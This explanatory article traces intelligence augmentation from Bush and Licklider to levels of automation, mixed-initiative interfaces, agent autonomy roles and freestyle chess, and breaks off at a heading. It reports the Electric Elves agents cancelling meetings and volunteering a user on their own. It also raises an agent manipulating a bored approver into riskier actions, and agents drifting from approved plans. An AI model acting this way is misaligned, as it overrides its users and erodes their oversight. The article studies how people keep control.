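# Intelligence augmentation and human-AI teams as an alternative to autonomous AI

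## What is intelligence augmentation, and where did the idea come from?

Intelligence augmentation is the use of machines to strengthen a person's thinking while the person sets the goals and makes the decisions. Engineers and psychologists worked out the idea between 1945 and 1962, before they had their own computers to test it on. The field developed alongside artificial intelligence, the attempt to build machines that do the thinking themselves, and the two have shared people, money and hardware ever since. Augmentation has recently gained new supporters who are concerned about safety. They argue that if AI systems that act on their own turn out to be dangerous, it might be better to build systems that help people think.

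Suppose a doctor wants to know whether giving a certain drug soon after a stroke reduces disability, and several hundred papers may bear on the question. She could review them with tools, such as a search engine and a program that puts the size and result of each trial into a table. She would pick the search terms, read the papers that look important, decide which trials to trust and write the conclusion. Or she could work in a team with an AI system. Both would screen the abstracts, and she would look again where their lists differ. The system might also flag two trials that seem to share patients, and draft the pages on side effects. Or she could type in the question and find a finished review in the morning. The system would then have chosen the search terms, the grounds for excluding a trial, how much weight to give each result and when to stop looking.

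Working with tools is the simplest form of augmentation. The overnight system is an autonomous agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human input. Autonomy comes in degrees, and a rough measure is how many of the choices in the review are made without the doctor. "Human-AI team" is a looser term that covers any person and AI system working on the same task, however they divide the work. If the doctor makes the final choice on every trial, the team is what chess players call a centaur, and it still counts as augmentation. If she signs off a list without checking it, the review is effectively autonomous.

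The same language model can be used in all of these arrangements. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. After this first stage of training, it is called a base model. It can write a plausible second half for an abstract, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Some researchers like this raw behaviour. Cyborgism, a 2023 proposal, would have people use base models to help them think about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. To make an assistant, developers train the base model further, typically on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, until it reliably responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. To make an agent, they run the assistant in a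 loop. The model proposes an action such as a search, a program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model proposes the next action, until it produces a final answer. Whether the model augments the doctor or replaces her depends on who makes which choices, so nobody can tell from the model alone.

### Trails and amplifiers

The history starts with Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had coordinated the war work of some six thousand American scientists and was looking for something they might do in peacetime. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that scientists were publishing far more than anyone could make use of. Mendel's laws of heredity had been overlooked for a generation because his paper didn't reach the few readers who could have built on it, and Bush was sure that similar losses were still happening. He put much of the blame on indexing. A library files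 an item in one place, under a letter or a number, so a reader who has found it must go back to the index and start again to find the next, whereas the mind moves directly from one item to another by association.

Bush's remedy was the memex, an imaginary desk with screens, a keyboard and a microfilm store so large that someone adding 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Its main feature, for Bush, was a key that permanently linked any two items. A series of links formed a trail, which the owner could name, annotate and follow again. In his example, a reader wonders why the short Turkish bow apparently beat the English longbow in the Crusades. The reader links an encyclopedia article to a passage in a history, notices that the elasticity of the materials matters, branches off into textbooks on the subject and adds a page of handwritten analysis. Years later, when a friend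 mentions people's resistance to new inventions, the trail is still there, and the reader copies it for the friend's own memex.

In Bush's example, the reader judges that elasticity matters, and the memex only stores the link. Bush held that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute", but that machines could do repetitive thought. He counted a great deal as repetitive. Once a person had chosen the data and the method, he thought, the rest was mere manipulation. This included formal logic, since a machine could derive conclusions from premises. He thought mathematicians were defined by their intuitive judgement about which manipulation to try. He therefore left the choosing to people, but was willing to give machines work that most people would have called thinking.

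W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), introduced the idea of an intelligence amplifier. He began his 1956 argument with a crane, whose driver lifts an enormous load by moving a handle. The handle creates no energy, but it lets the driver draw on the energy in coal. Ashby thought the ability to select could be amplified in the same way. He argued that most problems come down to picking the right item from a set, such as a number, a word, or a line through a pattern of dots. If intelligence is largely the ability to select well, he reasoned, anything that amplifies this ability also amplifies intelligence.

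He calculated the gain from using a thermostat. Someone who has to correct the temperature of a water bath up or down a hundred times a day makes 36,500 two-way choices in a year, or 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes only 1,000 bits of choosing, those 1,000 bits replace the 36,500, a gain of about 36 times. The difference comes from the other things that went into the thermostat's design and from the bath itself, whose temperature reaches the thermostat without passing through the person.

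A thermostat is more like an autonomous agent than like Bush's memex. Its owner no longer regulates the temperature, and the amplification works because one decision at the start replaces thousands later. Ashby went further in that direction and wondered whether people might build a regulator of much more than human capacity to deal with the ills of society. The early idea of amplifying intelligence thus already mixed helping a person decide with deciding in the person's place.

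### Licklider's working day

In the spring and summer of 1957, J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, tried to keep track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, and more hours telling an assistant how to plot them, but once the graphs existed he saw the relations at a glance. He once needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech. No two of the experimenters had measured noise in the same way, so he calculated for several hours to make the results comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

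The figure has become famous, but Licklider based it only on observations of himself. He knew that the sample was inadequate, and said he hoped he was not typical but feared that he was. He noticed early on that his main activity seemed to be keeping records. Whatever the exact percentage, he also observed that his choice of what to work on had depended, to an embarrassing extent, on how much clerical labour it would take. If that is common, a machine that takes over this labour will not only save time but also lead people to attempt different problems.

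Licklider called his proposal symbiosis, after partnerships in nature such as that between the fig tree and its pollinating insect. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with cases that are individually very unlikely but too numerous in total to ignore. The machine would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, look things up, run simulations and draw the graphs. All this had to happen fast enough to keep up with the user's thinking, and in 1960 it did not. A user might formulate a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for 47 seconds of computation and twenty feet of printed numbers. That was tolerable for someone who already knew what to ask, but Licklider was more interested in problems that people could not formulate without first trying things out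 on a machine.

He did not call a system symbiotic just because people worked in it. He had seen large computer centres that were meant to be fully automatic, where the operators did whatever the designers had failed to automate. He wrote that these people were there "more to help than to be helped".

Licklider did not expect symbiosis to last. He thought it sensible to concede to AI enthusiasts that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, but he expected a fairly long interim in which people and computers together made the main advances. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he added. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". In *Licklider 1960*, the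 AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) likewise reads Licklider as treating augmentation as a stage that may pass on the way to full automation but will last long enough to deserve thought.

The study group's date was decades too early, so the interim ran much longer than fifteen years. Licklider wanted people to set goals and make judgments because they were better at it than machines, but that argument stops holding when machines catch up. He gave no reason why people should keep those jobs afterwards, so anyone who now proposes augmentation as the safer course has to supply one.

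### Engelbart's whole system

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote the fullest early account of augmentation for the US Air Force's research office. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined the aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, lawyers, scientists and designers, whether these lasted twenty minutes or twenty years. As an example, he described an architect working at a screen about three feet wide, with a computer as a "clerk". The architect sketches a building into a hillside, enters the thickness of the walls, looks at the result from the road above, and changes it. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides whether to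 move it.

Engelbart pointed out that nobody tackles a complex problem with mental ability alone. People also rely on artifacts, from pencils to computers; language, meaning the concepts into which they divide the world and the symbols they attach to those concepts; methods for organising the work; and training in all of these. He differed from others in treating the person and these four aids as a single system to improve. He called it H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained.

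Writing a memo shows how the parts of the system depend on one another. The word "memo" tells the writer what sort of document it is and who should get it. The writer plans, composes, types and distributes it in an order set by habit or a rule of thumb. In 1962, Engelbart imagined giving the writer a machine that could copy passages from old drafts into new ones almost instantly. Typing would get faster, but more importantly, the writer could put down thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterwards, manage a more complicated argument, and keep working files that were too much trouble before. A change to a basic step like copying text makes new methods of writing worthwhile, and those methods create a use for further changes to the basic steps. Engelbart had described much of what word processors later did to writing.

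Engelbart also tried writing with a pencil tied to a brick. It was slower and less precise, hurried letters came out larger, and his arm soon tired. He asked what record-keeping, commerce and long written arguments would have been like if every pencil handled like that. He hypothesized that the means people have for manipulating symbols shape both their language and their capacity for intellectual work, though the experiment itself showed only that a bad tool makes writing worse.

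Engelbart and his colleagues first used "intelligence amplifier" as a joke, and they had no plan to make anyone cleverer. Engelbart came to accept Ashby's term on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system, since the native ability of the person in it doesn't change. This makes augmentation hard to measure. If a hospital gives a doctor a new search tool but she keeps working as before, a trial will measure only a fraction of what the tool could do for someone who had rebuilt her methods around it. But an enthusiast can excuse any poor result by saying that the users had not yet changed how they work. Engelbart chose to experiment because he saw no existing theory that could evaluate such a system as a whole.

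Engelbart wanted to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve the next ones, so he proposed to start by augmenting computer programmers. In December 1968, he demonstrated his group's work live at a computer conference in San Francisco. He edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links between documents, and shared his display by video with colleagues about thirty miles away. The demonstration became known as the "Mother of All Demos", and he is remembered chiefly for it and for the mouse. But the institute that bears his name maintains in *Historic Firsts* that his research focused mainly on the human side of the problem, not on technology.

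### Why so few tools for thought get built

Alan Kay, who worked on personal computing at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto in the 1970s, helped bring the idea from the laboratory to ordinary users. He argued that the aim should be a new medium for thought, which is broader than a tool. A drawing program, for example, contains many tools, but someone who works in it for years begins to have ideas they would not have had without it. Kay wrote in 1989 that using a personal computer would "change the thought patterns of an entire civilization". Bret Victor, a former Apple interface designer, works in the same tradition. He founded Dynamicland, a lab where people compute together in a room, using paper and other physical objects instead of individual screens.

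By 2019 the software designer Andy Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen were disappointed with the progress made. In their essay *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* (Matuschak and Nielsen, 2019), they recalled that Engelbart, asked in 2006 how much of his vision had been achieved, answered "about 2.8 percent". They granted that the early work had led to windows, word processors and interactive graphics. But they felt that computers had still not changed thinking the way writing had, and that few people in the technology industry were seriously trying to make them do so.

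Their explanation is mainly economic. A new way of representing or manipulating ideas costs a lot to invent and very little to copy, which makes it close to what economists call a public good. Companies underinvest in such goods because they cannot keep the benefit. Adobe spent heavily on Illustrator, its drawing program, and then Sketch and later Figma took over many of its best ideas without paying for the research. Video game companies constantly invent new interfaces even though they face the same copying, because a game earns most of its money in its first months, before imitations can do much harm. A serious tool for thought takes years to master, so its makers cannot rely on early sales in the same way.

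The other part of the explanation is how companies design products. Matuschak and Nielsen argue that the best tools contain original discoveries about their subject, which ordinary product development does not produce. They imagine a design firm in ancient Rome whose client wants better numerals. Interviewing users would lead to improved Roman numerals. To arrive at the Hindu-Arabic system, in which a digit's value depends on its position, the designer would also have to be a mathematical genius. *Tech industry culture rarely produces transformative tools for thought*, one of Matuschak's working notes, adds that toolmakers usually have no serious work of their own to use the tool on, and that deep research moves more slowly than the industry does.

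The reach of the copying argument is open to dispute. Matuschak's *Novel user interface ideas are public goods* records an objection from Conor White-Sullivan, a founder of the note-taking company Roam, that Figma had to be ten times better, in an area Adobe had neglected, to win a quarter share after thirty years. This suggests that imitators do not quickly ruin inventors in that industry. Matuschak calls the objection a good one. In his view, Adobe has defended its position through lock-in rather than interface ideas, so it understandably invests less in such ideas than in sales and training. Matuschak and Nielsen also concede that search engines, shared documents and programmers' tools are real tools for thought that found funding. That leaves the claim that the most fundamental tools, those most like language or number, go unbuilt. It is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can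 count the inventions that did not happen.

Others object to the standard itself. Mark Bernstein, who designs hypertext software, argues in a reply to the essay, also titled *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, that language is the wrong measure and that even Engelbart never claimed to meet it. The field also lacks an agreed definition of its subject. The designer Maggie Appleton thinks the concept is too young to have one, so in *tools for thought* she presents some well-known descriptions, including Engelbart's. She also wonders why people now treat apps for linking notes as the epitome of such tools.

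Matuschak and Nielsen also built Quantum Country, an online introduction to quantum computing with 112 questions embedded in its main essay. The site repeats each question at growing intervals, from days to months, as long as the reader keeps answering correctly. In one small trial, they withheld eight of the questions from 25 readers for two weeks while 16 others reviewed them as usual. Afterwards, the readers who had reviewed the questions got 96 per cent right, against 87 per cent for those who had not. The difference is probably real even with so few people, but the trial measured only memory and could not show whether these readers also thought better about quantum computing. The result suggests that tools for thought in 2019 were still far from meeting Kay's ambitions for civilisation.

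### What language models changed

In 1960 Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle. He observed that instructions to computers specify courses, which are the steps to take and their order, while instructions to people specify goals, which are what we want and how to know when it is done. For most of the next sixty years, the tools for thought in general use had to be told the steps, so their users had to learn menus, formulas or a programming language. A language model trained as an assistant accepts a goal in ordinary words. Our doctor can ask why two trials disagree, follow up with a question about patients over eighty, and change her mind halfway through, which is much closer to the quick exchange Licklider had hoped for. But a machine that accepts goals can also go on to choose the steps, so the advance that made augmentation easy also made agents possible.

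Matuschak and Nielsen expected work on tools for thought and work on artificial intelligence to merge or contribute to each other in the long run, and Nielsen had already argued with Shan Carter that AI could help people discover new tools. In 2019, however, they still saw building a general AI as a well-defined and well-funded goal, and tools for thought as an open-ended exploration with very little funding. They therefore judged tools for thought the better field for one more researcher to join. Language models blurred that contrast, since the best-funded AI projects now routinely produce systems that people use to think with.

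Language models also upset the old division of labour. Licklider left people to form hypotheses, ask the questions, remember that someone had done relevant work around 1947 and which journals might have published it, and judge what the machine produced. The models now do all of these things, some of them very well. Bush left people to choose the data and the method, and a model will readily propose both. The doctor can still decide for herself which trials to trust, but she can no longer justify this by saying that no machine could attempt it.

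## How can control be divided between a person and a machine?

If the doctor wants to keep some choices and hand over others, she needs a way to say which. Engineers who worked with remote machines needed one long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people on the surface control vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea, and how much of that control a computer might take over. They described ten levels of automation. In the short form that later papers use, these are:

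1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
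10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal in practice, though the definitions differ only slightly. Suppose that while the doctor is at lunch, a program proposes to leave a trial out of her review. At level 5 the trial stays in until she comes back. At level 6 the program treats her silence as consent, so the trial may be gone when she returns. From level 7 upwards she can only find out afterwards, if at all.

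One number describes a whole job only crudely, though. The doctor might let a program do all the searching but still want to pick every trial herself. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and acting on the choice. A designer sets a level of automation for each stage. The researchers also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing it, and can give them new things to coordinate.

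Both schemes fit current AI products, with some effort. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe an open-source agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, runs code and handles files. In one of their examples, an employee asks it to book a shuttle to work. It drafts a plan in ordinary sentences, which the employee can edit and must accept before anything happens. It then clicks through the booking site in a browser that the employee can watch, pause or take over, and it stops for approval before a high-stakes step such as the booking itself. On the ten-level scale, the plan is at level 5 and most of the clicking is at level 7. The four stages give a clearer picture:

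| Stage | What Magentic-UI does | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Opens and reads web pages, showing each step | 7 |
| Analysing it | Works out an answer, which the user can trace back | 7 |
| Choosing | Proposes a plan and waits; picks the individual clicks itself | 5 for the plan, 7 for the clicks |
| Acting | Carries out ordinary steps; waits before high-stakes ones | 7, or 5 when the stakes are high |

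These scales describe designs but do not show which works best. Sharing a stage between a person and a machine does not always combine their strengths. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people controlled a changing system at various levels of automation. Performance was significantly worse when person and machine generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. Automating the choice among options lowered people's workload and left them more aware of the situation, but improved performance only slightly.

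It is unclear how well such results apply to real workplaces. In a reply to the human factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted research to move from constrained laboratory tasks towards the problems that designers of real systems face.

### When to act, ask or wait

A fixed level of automation treats every case the same, even when the machine's confidence varies widely between cases. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the machine may start an action or ask a question, so the machine needs a rule for when to step in. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, derived one for LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that helped people schedule meetings from their email. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user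 would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.

Call this probability p. There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits. Give each outcome a utility u, a number for how good it is for the user. Then the expected values are:

Acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

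Waiting: p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, unwanted)

The system should act when the first is larger. To simplify, let G be what the user gains if the system acts rather than waits when the service is wanted, and let C be what the user loses if it acts rather than waits when it isn't. Acting is better when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × C, so the threshold is:

p* = C / (C + G)

If a wrong action loses 4 and a right one gains 1, the threshold is 4/5, so the system should act only when the action is at least 80 per cent likely to be right. At 90 per cent, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 more than waiting. At 70 per cent it is worth 0.5 less, so a system that is right seven times out of ten would do harm by acting every time.

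LookOut could also ask the user whether to act. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but less convenient than having the right thing done without being asked. Suppose the interruption reduces the value to the user by 0.2, whatever the answer. Asking is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if the user wants the service and −0.2 if not. The average is p − 0.2, so asking beats waiting once p passes 20 per cent. Acting without asking is worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which overtakes asking only at 95 per cent. The option to ask therefore replaces the single threshold of 80 per cent with two. The system waits below 20 per cent, asks between 20 and 95, and acts above 95.

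Being able to ask questions therefore makes the system respond at a much lower level of confidence and act alone only at a much higher one. As the penalty for asking rises, the two thresholds move towards each other. At a penalty of 0.8 they meet at the original threshold of 80 per cent, and above that penalty asking is never worthwhile.

The thresholds also depend on the situation. The threshold for acting is higher when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted calendar is worse then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the system fails to help. Horvitz let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. He also tried to limit the harm from wrong guesses. If LookOut could not identify a day and time, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. If the user did not answer its question, it made an apologetic gesture and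 disappeared.

The derivation is sound, but the rule's results depend on the numbers put into it. A system that reports 95 per cent confidence but is right 70 per cent of the time will act when it should ask. Someone also has to set the penalty for a wrong action at 4, and that choice determines much of the division of control in advance. The value of asking is also calculated on the assumption that the user will answer.

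### The Electric Elves

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which a machine's freedom to act rises or falls during a task. An early test was the Electric Elves, a system of software assistants used by a research group at the University of Southern California in 2000. Each member had an assistant called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. The group learned from the test what happens when users don't answer.

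*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the early version failed. Each Friday agent learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers, one for what to do and one for whether to ask first. When the rules said to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for a reply, while colleagues sat in the meeting room wondering whether to start. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided alone.

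This helped, but problems appeared once they left the system running around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five minutes ran out. A third, correctly applying a rule it had learned, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give.

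Scerri and colleagues concluded that a single handover of control, whether to the user or to Friday, was too rigid. The user often knew best but might be unreachable, while Friday was always available but sometimes had little basis for a decision. They replaced the single handover with a planned sequence they called a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if no answer came, ask again, and decide alone only as a last resort. The postponement bothers everyone a little, but it allows time for a better decision.

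To compare strategies, they calculated an expected value for each. Counted minute by minute, the value of asking the user and taking the decision back after T minutes is:

the sum, over each minute t up to T, of P(t) × [Q(user) − W(t)], plus P(no answer by T) × [Q(Friday) − W(T)]

Here P is the probability of an answer at that minute, Q is the expected quality of a decision by the user or by Friday, and W is the penalty for having kept everybody waiting. When the user was in the office and had an active part in a small meeting, deciding at once scored 14.8 on the researchers' arbitrary scale. Asking and waiting for as long as it took scored −277, because the researchers assumed that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially. Asking first and then deciding alone scored 41.9. When the user was away from the department and would only be listening in a large meeting, asking first added nothing,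 and it scored 14.6, the same as deciding at once.

The working system used a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one to another, and computes the best action in each. A single meeting had 2,800 situations. The penalties in the process ruled out postponing a meeting four times or more. Users could add their own absolute rules, and some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or from acting alone at times when they knew they would always answer it.

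Ten people used the Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those delays on their own. With the new method, they never repeated the four failures. Their remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. People disliked having their location posted on a web page, and some began arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant treated them as late and moved the meeting.

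This was a serious trial in daily use, but the users included the system's designers, and there was no comparable group working without it. The model also assumed that any answer users gave was correct. That is reasonable when the question is whether someone will be at a three o'clock meeting, but much less reasonable when an agent asks someone to approve forty lines of analysis.

Unexpectedly, Friday asked its user most often when the model's penalty for rescheduling was moderate. When the penalty was low, a mistake hardly mattered, so Friday went ahead without asking. When it was very high, leaving the meeting alone was clearly best. A system can therefore ask very little and still behave sensibly, so the number of questions it asks is a poor measure of how much control its user has.

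### Roles for the users of AI agents

Friday chose from a small, fixed set of actions. An agent built on a language model can attempt almost anything its user can describe, so nobody can list its options in advance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) therefore starts from what is left for the user to do. It illustrates five user roles with one request, to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

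As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. As a collaborator, the user splits the work with the agent, perhaps assigning it the reading and doing the data analysis, and can take over any part at any time. As a consultant, the user advises while the agent leads, and can request changes but may be unable to take control. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it needs a password, help or permission for a consequential action. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

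Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at the operator level and OpenAI's Operator, despite its name, at the collaborator level. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, an approver works at level 5 for a short list of actions and at roughly level 7 for everything else. The approver's control then depends largely on who writes the list and whether the agent can recognise a consequential action.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can build a very capable agent that still consults its user before every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues tied autonomy and capability more closely, linking higher autonomy to progress towards general AI. ("Consultant" refers to the AI in the 2023 scale but to the user in the 2025 one.) If Feng and colleagues are right, developers can use a better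 model without giving users a smaller role.

They have more trouble keeping the two apart when measuring them. They propose testing an agent with no help, then adding user involvement until it reaches a given score, and setting its autonomy level by how much help it needed. But an agent designed to run alone may fail without help simply because it isn't very good, and the test would then give it a lower autonomy level. This confusion could matter in practice, because they propose that an outside body use such tests to certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts organisations' in-house agents by risk, already uses the five roles and requires stricter controls at the higher levels.

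People can also have less control than their assigned role suggests. Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will lose interest and start agreeing to everything. This is a form of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough), which could also undermine permission prompts in coding agents. They add that an agent with its own aims could exploit this by gradually getting a bored user to approve riskier actions.

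Asking less often would keep approvals meaningful, but the agent would then have to pick the right moments. In Magentic-UI, a coordinating program assigns each step of the plan to the user or to one of several specialised agents, based on a short description of each. The user's description says to interrupt only for clarifying questions or help, and only after the other agents have failed. Mozannar and colleagues chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data on when an interruption was right. The instruction covers far more situations than LookOut's threshold, which anyone could inspect and change, but it doesn't specify how bad a wrong action is assumed to be. An agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing doesn't register a failure, so the rule gives it no reason to ask, and the mistake has to be caught at the approval step or by the user watching the screen.

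Researchers have begun to test such designs on people with real work to do. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) recruited participants who needed to plan a trip, analyse a table of data or write a survey of research, and paid them $8 an hour to do it with an agent. In a comparison directly relevant to mixed initiative, each participant worked with the agent once in strict turns and once without that restriction, and rated the result and their satisfaction from 1 to 5. But everyone did the turn-taking session first, so practice could explain part of any preference for the freer one.

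In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, a theoretical paper, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any division of control agreed at the start will hold. Research on teams has generally assumed that members who share an understanding of the situation, and keep updating it, will stay coordinated. Lou and colleagues give three reasons why this may fail with AI agents. First, an agent revises its steps as it works, so approving its plan does not determine what it will do. Second, it writes fluently whether or not the evidence is good, so its account of the work is hard to judge. Third, a model update, a new tool or a longer memory can change how it behaves between sessions, sometimes without the user knowing.

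The doctor might approve a plan to search three databases and exclude trials with fewer than fifty patients. When one database is unavailable, the agent substitutes another, and a month later an updated model applies the fifty-patient minimum to each group in a trial. Even if she and the agent agreed at every point about what the plan says, she would have lost control of which trials were included. Lou and colleagues conclude that people have to keep renewing such agreements during the work. Each renewal takes some of the user's attention, and a user running several agents at once has less for each one.

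## What happened to human-computer teams in chess?

The effect of sharing work with a machine is easier to judge in chess than in a doctor's review of stroke trials. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a strong engine (a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves) can grade each move afterwards. People have also played alongside engines since 1998, when the best humans and machines were close in strength, so the results cover the whole period in which the machines pulled ahead.

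### Two amateurs and three computers

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with a computer instead of against one, in a format he called Advanced Chess. He played Veselin Topalov, another leading grandmaster, in León, Spain, each with a PC running the chess software of his choice. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalled beating Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers, they drew 3–3. He thought the engines had caught both players' tactical mistakes and so cancelled his advantage in calculation. The Independent's *Chess* column called the match "an utterly futile exercise". Six games are too few to prove much, and because both men had engines, the match could not show whether a team was better than an engine alone.

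In 2005 the Playchess website held a "freestyle" tournament, in which entrants could get help from chess engines, books, friends or grandmasters. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won it with three ordinary computers. Their chess ratings were 1685 and under 1400, while grandmasters usually have ratings above 2500. In the final they beat a grandmaster, Vladimir Dobrov. Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that this combination was also superior to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

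The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked a few candidate moves, usually three at most, from their own experience or from what the engines agreed on. Each explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones using Shredder and Fritz. They also prepared openings in depth. In the decisive game against Dobrov, they used a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. A few moves later, almost every engine they consulted ranked a quiet pawn move first, but they moved their queen instead, to make Dobrov misplace his queen. A few moves after that, Fritz still rated Dobrov's position slightly better, but they went on to win.

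"Weak human" is misleading for these two. Stephen says in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that he had played over 10,000 engine games on the site, so he was a novice only at unaided chess, which is what ratings measure. The defeat of the strongest computers is also less clear than Kasparov made it sound. Hydra, a chess supercomputer built by the event's sponsors, entered twice. The version that played alone scored 3.5 out of 8, and a larger version, which had human help and ran software installed two days earlier, scored 4. With so few games, luck could explain much of the outcome, and the winners admitted that they had nearly lost one game of an earlier match.

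In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what a person could add to a chess engine. The person could steer its search away from unpromising lines, decide when a move deserved more time, and set traps in openings that the opposing program was known to play. Cowen gave most weight to a fourth contribution, noticing where engines' analyses differed and having them search deeper there. This only required knowing, for example, that one program was better in endgames and another in defence.

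### Regan's comparison of the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at Buffalo, tried to measure the teams' advantage from the moves themselves. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate every reasonable move in 129 games from three freestyle finals of 2007 and 2008. They counted any shortfall in value between the move played and the best one available as error. They compared these games with 84 that leading engines had played alone in the same period, and with 90 from a 2013 engine championship. A statistical model converted the errors into Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength. A player who is d points ahead should score, on average, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a draw as half.

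| Games | Rating, all moves (95% range) | Rating, first 60 moves (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The teams were rated 121 points above the engines of their day, which predicts a score of 67 per cent. But games between engines ran much longer, and the late moves lowered the engines' rating. Over the first 60 moves, the teams led by only 56 points, which predicts a score of 58 per cent, and the ranges just overlap.

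The comparison has other weaknesses. The engines ran on standard PCs, while freestyle entrants could use any hardware they liked. Weaker teams had already been eliminated before the finals. Many teams had also used earlier versions of Rybka, so a later version might be biased toward their moves. Regan (2013), in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, had addressed that last problem by grading a larger set of games with a different engine, Stockfish 4. The set included 850 freestyle performances and 849 by engines of the same years. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's preferred move, but slightly under half when ranked by average error.

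The two measures may disagree because of the kind of game the teams played. Regan and colleagues found that people steered towards positions with one clearly best move, even when they had engines to advise them. Any strong player finds the best move more often in such positions, so agreement with Stockfish is probably an inflated measure of the teams' skill. The teams most likely had an advantage in 2007 and 2008, but a smaller one than is popularly believed, and they did not always finish ahead. In June 2007 a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first of 112 entrants in a preliminary stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final, which a human-computer team won.

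### When did people stop helping?

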